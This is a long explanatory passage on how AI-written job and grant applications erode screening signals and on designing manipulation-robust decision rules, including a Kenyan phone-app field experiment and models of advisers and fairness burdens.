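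Employers need a quick way to choose among so many applications. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin describes employers receiving "around 60 applications within a few minutes". But by 2024, the letters no longer predicted whether the freelancer would do the job well. Among letters that the site's tool had written, those that took longer were less tailored, perhaps because applicants edited out some of the matching phrases. Time spent still predicted good work, but employers couldn't see it. If the site showed it to them, applicants could inflate it by leaving the page open for longer.

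Galdin and Silbert's most quoted result comes from a simulation, in which the ablest fifth of workers are hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. They modeled the freelance market as it was before ChatGPT, then calculated what would happen without cover letters. Abler freelancers tended to charge more, so without letters to justify the price they lost work to cheaper rivals. Average wages in the simulation fell by 5%. Employers were hardly affected, because lower wages offset the weaker hires.

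The simulation is best read as an extreme case, because real letters had lost much, but not all, of their value by 2024, and employers could turn to other information. Cui and colleagues found that employers did so after the site introduced its letter-writing button. The link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, while the link between the freelancer's reputation score and a reply rose by 22%. Letters lost more of their influence on employers who had hired recently, probably because those employers knew the usual applicants and noticed the change. Knowledge gained from seeing many cases can help the people who choose as well as those who apply.

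Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall number of hires, wages or the share of jobs completed in the five months after the launch. But employers can hire as many people as before and still choose worse ones. Relying on reputation also makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job.

Access to the button raised people's chance of a reply by only about 5%, and that result didn't hold up in all the checks. Most people sent the draft almost unchanged. Applications received more offers when people spent longer editing the draft, even among applications by the same person. The editing may have improved the letter, or people may have spent more time on the jobs that suited them best.

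### Can readers still recognise expertise?

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports an online experiment run in 2023. Each of the 343 writers produced cover letters or investor pitches for two fields, one where they had experience and one where they had none. For each field, they wrote one version without ChatGPT and then one with it. The 801 readers, who had hired or invested in those fields, estimated the chance that each writer had real experience.

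ChatGPT made the texts better and more alike. Cowgill and colleagues estimate that it increased readers' errors by 4 to 9% and made readers 6 to 9% more willing to pay for other evidence, such as a background check.

The size of the damage depends on how one measures error. Going by the published counts, the average squared error rose from 0.304 to 0.307, about 1%, before any adjustment for who wrote and who read each text. On a logarithmic scale, which gives extra weight to losing an almost correct answer, the rise was about 9%. Readers already did worse than someone who answered 50% every time, whose average squared error would have been 0.25.

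Readers judged writers from countries where English isn't the main language more accurately when those writers used ChatGPT. It improved the experts' texts more than the non-experts', possibly because experts know their field's English terms and can correct the chatbot's mistakes. An employer that rejected all AI-written letters would lose this benefit and might turn away good candidates who only needed help with the language.

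*Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, without earning them more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that matter less to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI gave more weight to good human-written letters, but only when they could identify them. On Freelancer.com, tailored letters lost influence whether or not the site's AI tool had written them, which also hurt applicants who still wrote their own.

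### What employers do now

Much of the evidence on employers' practice comes from companies with something to sell. Pagan and colleagues cite a survey by ResumeBuilder, a site about writing CVs, whose headline is that seven in ten companies would use AI in hiring in 2025. That could include having a chatbot draft a job advert, so the figure doesn't show how many let a model reject people. The site also claims that three in four job seekers who used ChatGPT to write a CV got an interview, but without a similar group who didn't use it, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT helped. Surveys by companies that sell screening software call for the same caution, because their customers are more likely than other employers to use it.

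The research supports putting less weight on cover letters and more on work history, samples or a supervised test, though these cost more and can shut out beginners. If a model does the first screening, it should see the whole application, because the choice of writing model mattered less when the CV was available. The research also supports testing a screening model before using it, by giving it several versions of the same candidate's application and checking whether the score changes.

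Organizations that screen applications with a language model should test it on the same documents it will see in use. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the judge most affected by the choice of writing model when it saw letters alone, and the least affected when it also saw the CV. DeepSeek V3.2 was more affected when it saw both. A new version of either model could behave differently again, so one test isn't enough. These shifts also make it harder for a CV service to sell a method that keeps working.

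Applicants and employers are unlikely to notice this bias in ordinary use, because employers don't know which model wrote a letter and rejected applicants don't know which model read it. The EU's AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk and requires companies to assess it, but Pagan and colleagues say that current guidance doesn't specifically cover bias based on which model wrote the text.

### Limits on grant applications

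Research funders have a similar problem, except that a proposal takes an expert hours to review. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, reported in 2025 that AI tools had enabled some researchers to submit more than 40 different applications in one round. Its new policy limits each lead researcher to six applications per calendar year, starting with those due on 25 September 2025 (NIH, 2025). Renewals and resubmissions count towards the six, but training grants and conference grants don't.

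The limit removes most of the advantage of sending many weak proposals. If each has a 5% chance of success, 40 proposals give an 87% chance of at least one grant, and six give 26%. The limit resembles the one-entry rule in the visa lottery, but it also affects honest researchers, because revising a rejected proposal uses up another of the six. NIH expected it to affect relatively few people, since most researchers submit fewer proposals than it allows.

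The cap applies to each researcher, so a consultant or university office that prepares proposals for 50 researchers can still handle up to 300 a year. NIH also sends applicants the reviewers' written comments, so such an office gets far better feedback than a service that sends out CVs. The comments help it give honest advice, and also learn which phrases reviewers like.

NIH also refuses to treat an application as the researcher's original work if AI substantially developed any section of it. If it discovers this after making an award, it can stop the grant and refer the case for a misconduct inquiry. NIH says it will use detection software, which can flag wording that looks AI-generated but can't show whether the idea came from the researcher. The software could fail to distinguish a scientist who used a chatbot to correct the English from one who asked it for a project.

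There seems to be no published measurement of the cap's effect, and simply comparing the years before and after it would be unreliable. According to AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), the number of NIH awards fell in both fiscal 2025 and 2026. A government shutdown also began on 1 October 2025, six days after the cap took effect, and lasted until 11 November. A better test would compare researchers who used to send more than six applications a year with those who sent five or six. NIH has also proposed limiting how many research grants one person can hold at once, as discussed in its *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026). That would spread money among more researchers but do little to reduce the number of applications.

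Another way to cope is to let AI make the first round of rejections. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reports that AI eliminated half the applications to a British cybersecurity research competition, paid for by the national funder UK Research and Innovation, before any person had read them. Models that screen CVs favour AI-written ones, but nobody seems to have tested whether models that screen proposals do the same. Until someone does, researchers who write their own proposals have reason to worry that they are at a disadvantage.

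AI may also be making proposals more alike. Kovalenko (2026), in *ШІ допомагає готувати грантові заявки*, a Ukrainian summary of a Times Higher Education article, describes a study of about 6,000 proposals to the NIH and the US National Science Foundation, along with 131,000 funded grants from 2021 to 2025. The more a proposal appeared to be AI-written, the more it resembled projects that had already been funded. The tools could be causing this, or researchers with conventional ideas may use them more.

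Either way, a screening model that rewards resemblance to past successes would add to the problem. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who wants to study how AI news systems serve speakers of a small language. There is no dataset yet and no agreed measure of success, so a rival project on a popular English-language system will look more feasible. If funders always choose the project that is ready to start, the small language will remain poorly studied. A grant adviser who had seen hundreds of results might tell the researcher to switch to English, which would improve the odds but abandon the original question.

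## Rules trained to expect manipulation, and a field experiment in Kenya

Google, Pearson and the credit bureaus changed their rules after people had found ways around them. An operator can also plan for manipulation when it first builds a rule, by predicting how applicants will respond and choosing the rule that will make the fewest errors once they do. To do this, it needs to know how hard the rule is to manipulate, and advisers are paid to make manipulation easier.

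### Three ways to allow for manipulation

The simplest approach is to raise the cutoff by as much as applicants can fake, as in the basic model. This sorts people correctly only if everyone can fake about the same amount.

Another approach is to give less weight to data that people can easily change. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, start from the premise that the more a decision depends on a piece of data, the more people manipulate it and the less it reveals. A designer can therefore do better by committing in advance to give the data less weight than would seem best once they arrive. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) finds that a lower weight can help even if it doesn't reduce manipulation, because applicants then compete harder on the features that cause good results, where the most able applicants have an advantage.

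The most ambitious way to account for manipulation when training a rule is to estimate how hard it is for people to change each feature, use this to predict how they would respond to any possible rule, and pick the rule with the smallest error after they respond. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) did this with real people in Kenya, apparently for the first time.

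### Two features, one of them cheap to fake

Suppose an applicant's true quality is 1.4 × A + B, where A and B are unrelated features that each vary by about one unit between people. A is the better guide to quality. The operator computes a score, a × A + b × B, and each extra point is worth 1 to the applicant.

Shifting a feature by d costs ½cd², where c measures how hard the feature is to change. An applicant gains most by shifting A by a/c, and likewise for B. Half the applicants can't change either feature, and the rest are clients of an adviser who has lowered c to 0.5 for A and 4 for B.

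If the operator uses the true weights, clients raise A by 2.8 and B by 0.25, which adds 1.4 × 2.8 + 0.25 = 4.17 to their scores. The operator can subtract the average gain from everyone's score, but clients will still score 2.085 too high and everyone else 2.085 too low. In general, the average squared error is

$$(1.4-a)^2 + (1-b)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}G^2, \qquad G = \frac{a^2}{0.5} + \frac{b^2}{4}$$

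where G is the clients' gain. The first two terms are the price of ignoring real information, and the last is the price of manipulation.

| Rule | Weight on A | Weight on B | Clients' gain | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores manipulation | 1.4 | 1 | 4.17 | 4.35 |
| Drops the cheap feature | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.98 |
| Minimises error after manipulation | 0.67 | 0.88 | 1.09 | 0.85 |

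The best rule still uses A but gives more weight to B, even though A is more informative about quality. Dropping every feature that people can fake discards too much information.

The error comes entirely from the difference between clients and everyone else. If all the applicants had the same adviser, each would gain 4.17, the operator could subtract that amount, and the true weights would give no error. Each applicant would still have spent 2.085, but would end up with their original score.

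### The temptation to retrain

If an operator adopts the weights in the last row, they will soon look wrong in new data. Clients now manipulate A only moderately, so A again looks like a good predictor. Fitting a standard model to these data would raise A's weight from 0.67 to 0.92, and the error would rise to about 1.2 once clients had responded.

This is why Frankel and Kartik's designer has to commit. Their slides on the paper list Google Search, Amazon's product rankings and government targeting as cases where a designer can commit. Commitment is harder in lending, because competition pushes lenders to use credit scores in whatever way looks best at the time. A lender that deliberately underused the score would risk losing good borrowers to a rival that didn't.

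Regular retraining, the usual practice in industry, can fail badly. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a rule with three features, the most informative of which was the easiest to fake. The standard rule gave that feature a weight of 3.01, and its predictions became very inaccurate once people began faking it. Retraining cut the weight to about zero, so people stopped faking the feature, and the next retraining restored the weight to 3.01. Each version looked accurate on its own training data, but the average squared error in use swung between about 1,500 and 4,200. A rule that allowed for manipulation had an error of about 7. The simulation's parameters make manipulation unusually damaging, but the example shows how an operator can keep updating a rule without improving it.

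### An app that paid people for how they used their phones

Some lenders in Kenya decide on small loans by analysing how applicants use their phones. CGAP, an organisation that works on access to finance, estimated in 2018 that 27% of Kenyan adults had a digital loan outstanding. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster had studied one lender's approvals for months with 30 SIM cards, worked out its algorithm, and then taken $30,000 in a day.

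Björkegren and colleagues worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to build an Android app that imitated such a lender's. It ran in the background on the phones of 1,557 people and recorded more than 1,000 measures of activity such as calls, texts and app use. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people according to what it guessed about them, such as their income or intelligence.

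Every Wednesday, participants got a notification to open that week's challenge, and a week later they received their earnings by mobile money. There were three kinds of challenge. In control weeks, people earned a fixed amount whatever they did, which revealed their normal behaviour. Simple challenges paid for one behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. Complex challenges offered up to 1,000 shillings (about 10 dollars) if the app guessed that the participant was, say, a high earner.

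### Measuring what it costs to fake a phone habit

The simple challenges measured the costs. The researchers chose the behaviour and the rate of pay at random, and some rates were negative, so people lost money for each call or text. The cost c is calculated from how much behaviour changed for each cent offered.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost c | Extra actions a week if each one pays a cent |
|---|---|---|
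| Sending a text | 0.035 | about 29 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | about 2 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | about 1 |
| Making a call that the other person misses | 1.91 | about 0.5 |

Complex measures, such as how much a person's texting varies from day to day, were much harder for people to change than simple counts. Paying people to change one habit could also change another. For example, people paid for missed incoming calls sent more texts, perhaps asking friends to call them.

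The difficulty of manipulation also varied between people. Those who described themselves as good with technology found it 9% easier, but such visible traits left most of the variation unexplained. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability found manipulation twice as easy as someone at the 10th. These hidden differences cause the problem in the two-feature example, and Björkegren and colleagues found that much of their method's benefit came from allowing for them.

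### How the robust rule did

The researchers then trained two rules for each characteristic, using at most three behaviours so that people could read the rule on a small screen. The standard rule used LASSO, a common method that keeps only the most useful predictors, while the robust rule also used the measured costs to allow for manipulation. To identify high earners, the standard rule added 0.625 cents for each call made and 0.065 for each text received, and subtracted 0.395 for each text sent. The robust rule lowered the weight on calls only slightly, to 0.542, cut the penalty for texts sent to 0.107, and replaced texts received with a penalty for evening texts, a behaviour that cost more to change.

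Some participants learned only which characteristic the app rewarded. Others saw the formula and a calculator with sliders that showed what they would earn. The table gives the typical gap in dollars, averaged over all characteristics, between what the rule paid people and what their true characteristics should have earned them.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, no reason to manipulate | 3.66 | 3.74 |
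| Participants know only the target | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Participants know the rule, predicted | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Participants know the rule, actual | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Without manipulation, the robust rule was slightly worse, as expected. Once participants knew the rule, the robust rule's error was 11% smaller than the standard rule's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. For income alone, the robust rule was 5% better, which could easily be due to chance.

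Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. If an operator switched to the robust rule and disclosed it, error would be 9.3% higher than under the hidden standard rule and about 11% higher than under the hidden robust rule.

Participants who knew only the target often guessed wrongly about what the rule rewarded, like the borrowers in the Prosper simulation. Their behaviour moved in the rewarded direction in 38.5% of the comparisons, against 75.4% for those who had seen the formula. Few of the individual shifts were statistically significant.

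Two results limit what an operator can infer from this. Phone data explained less than 3% of the differences in income between participants, so most of the error did not come from manipulation. The cost estimates also correctly predicted that the robust rule would do better, but they greatly overstated its advantage. They predicted an error of 7.78 for the standard rule, when the actual error was 4.64, and came close for the robust rule.

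### Advisers and the measured cost

Participants in Kenya dealt with the app alone, and the researchers limited learning from earlier weeks by never giving people a hidden challenge for a characteristic whose formula they had already seen. But people who had the formula and the calculator knew as much as a perfect adviser could have told them, so the disclosure test reasonably approximates knowing everything that could be learned across cases. An earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), cites a case from Colombia in which local officials learned the formula for welfare eligibility, and manipulation then reached an amount equal to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

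The experiment did not test an adviser who also lowers the cost of manipulation. Software that sent texts automatically would bring the cost of a text close to zero for everyone who installed it, so the measured value of 0.035 would be wrong for them. In the two-feature example, suppose the adviser halves both costs and the operator doesn't notice. The clients' gain doubles, and the error rises from 0.85 to 2.03 under the robust rule and from 4.35 to about 21.7 under the standard rule. If the operator measured the new costs and retrained, the weights would become 0.44 and 0.79 and the error would fall to 1.26.

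Writing a tailored cover letter suddenly took less effort when Freelancer.com launched its letter-writing button in April 2023. Cui and colleagues estimate that using it made a letter 1.31 standard deviations more tailored, with the biggest gains for people who had written the least tailored letters before. The link between tailoring and employer replies weakened within the first month, so a rule trained in March on the effort a good letter took would have been out of date by May.

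Operators have cheaper ways to keep their estimates current than a long experiment. According to the study's online appendix (2026), the researchers got almost the same cost estimates using only one week of data per person, which suits a lender whose applicants apply once. They also asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to each payment. The guesses were generally too low and only loosely related to the measured costs (a correlation of 0.30), but a rule trained on them still captured most of the predicted benefit for income, though none for intelligence. Operators can also use the prices advisers charge. For example, if online shops sell a credit dispute letter for 5 dollars, an estimate of 50 is too high.

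### When the rule sets the price

An adviser's prices depend partly on the rule. *Learning Classifiers That Induce Markets* (Sommer, Hikri and colleagues, 2025) models a market in which each feature has one seller, who sets the price that brings in the most money. Applicants buy whichever feature adds the most to their score per dollar, so prices settle in proportion to the weights. If the operator halves the weight on test scores relative to other features, the relative price of test coaching also halves, and coaching remains as good a buy as before. This weakens the case for giving less weight to features that applicants can buy.

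Raising the cutoff also does less than the basic model suggests, because sellers cut their prices to keep their customers. In one of the paper's examples, the scores separated qualified from unqualified people perfectly before anyone could buy features. Once people could buy them, no cutoff gave more than 55% accuracy if everyone had the same budget. When the best applicants had up to five times as much to spend as the worst, a high enough cutoff gave about 95% accuracy, because sellers earned more by charging prices that unqualified people couldn't pay.

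In a more troubling example, a rule based on an informative feature was at best 29% accurate, while one based on a feature unrelated to quality reached 96%, because qualified people had more money and only they could afford the feature. An operator that cared only about accuracy would choose the second rule and in effect select by wealth. Sommer and colleagues assume that sellers avoid a price war. Real advisers often compete, which would lower prices and let more unqualified people through.

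The cost of manipulation can also depend on the previous year's rule. When American colleges made admission tests optional during the pandemic, demand and prices for test coaching fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and activities outside school. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) models a college that knows this year's costs but only a range for next year's, which depends on the weights it chooses now. In simulations based partly on real admissions data, a rule that accounted for this dependence gave up some accuracy in the first year but had a smaller total loss over the two years, partly because it shifted next year's costs so that manipulation became less attractive.

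### Who pays for a strict rule

In the basic model, the raised cutoff already forced honest people to spend effort or money to look better than they were. Milli and colleagues, in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018), define the "social burden" as the average effort or expense a qualified person needs to be accepted. They prove that this burden rises whenever an operator does better by tightening a rule against manipulation. It can also fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups.

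Advisers make the problem worse because a single cutoff can't suit both their clients and everyone else. In the basic model, people with a true score of 60 or more deserve to pass, passing is worth 20, and each extra point costs 2. Suppose each point costs advisers' clients only 1, so they can raise their scores by 20 points while unassisted applicants can raise theirs by 10. Suppose also that some people refuse to fake anything.

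| Cutoff | Clients pass from a true score of | Unassisted applicants who fake pass from | Applicants who won't fake pass from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| 75 | 55 | 65 | 75 |
| 80 | 60 | 70 | 80 |

At a cutoff of 70, the operator passes undeserving clients. At 80, it sorts the clients correctly but rejects deserving people who have no adviser. At 75, it makes both mistakes. Every cutoff in the table rejects some qualified people who won't fake.

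Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, prove that this happens generally when one group has lower manipulation costs than another. The operator's best rule wrongly admits some of the low-cost group and wrongly excludes some of the high-cost group. They also find cases where paying part of the disadvantaged group's costs helps only the operator and leaves both groups worse off.

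An operator could accept a somewhat less accurate rule to reduce the burden the rule imposes. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) adds a term to the training objective that lets the operator make this trade-off. The operator still has to decide how much accuracy to give up, and the people who would benefit have no say in that decision.

Employers that screen CVs can also give every applicant the same help. *Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the employer run every CV through a language model and consider the rewritten version alongside the original. Applicants who didn't use AI get the benefit of a rewrite, while those who already used a good tool gain less from a second one. In the paper's model, this makes hiring fairer and more accurate, and with enough rewrites the gap due to unequal access to AI tools disappears.

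This removes differences in wording, which language models have made nearly free to manipulate. An employer can do it without knowing who had help or what the help cost. It doesn't remove invented jobs or degrees, and the employer would have to check that the rewriting model didn't add any.
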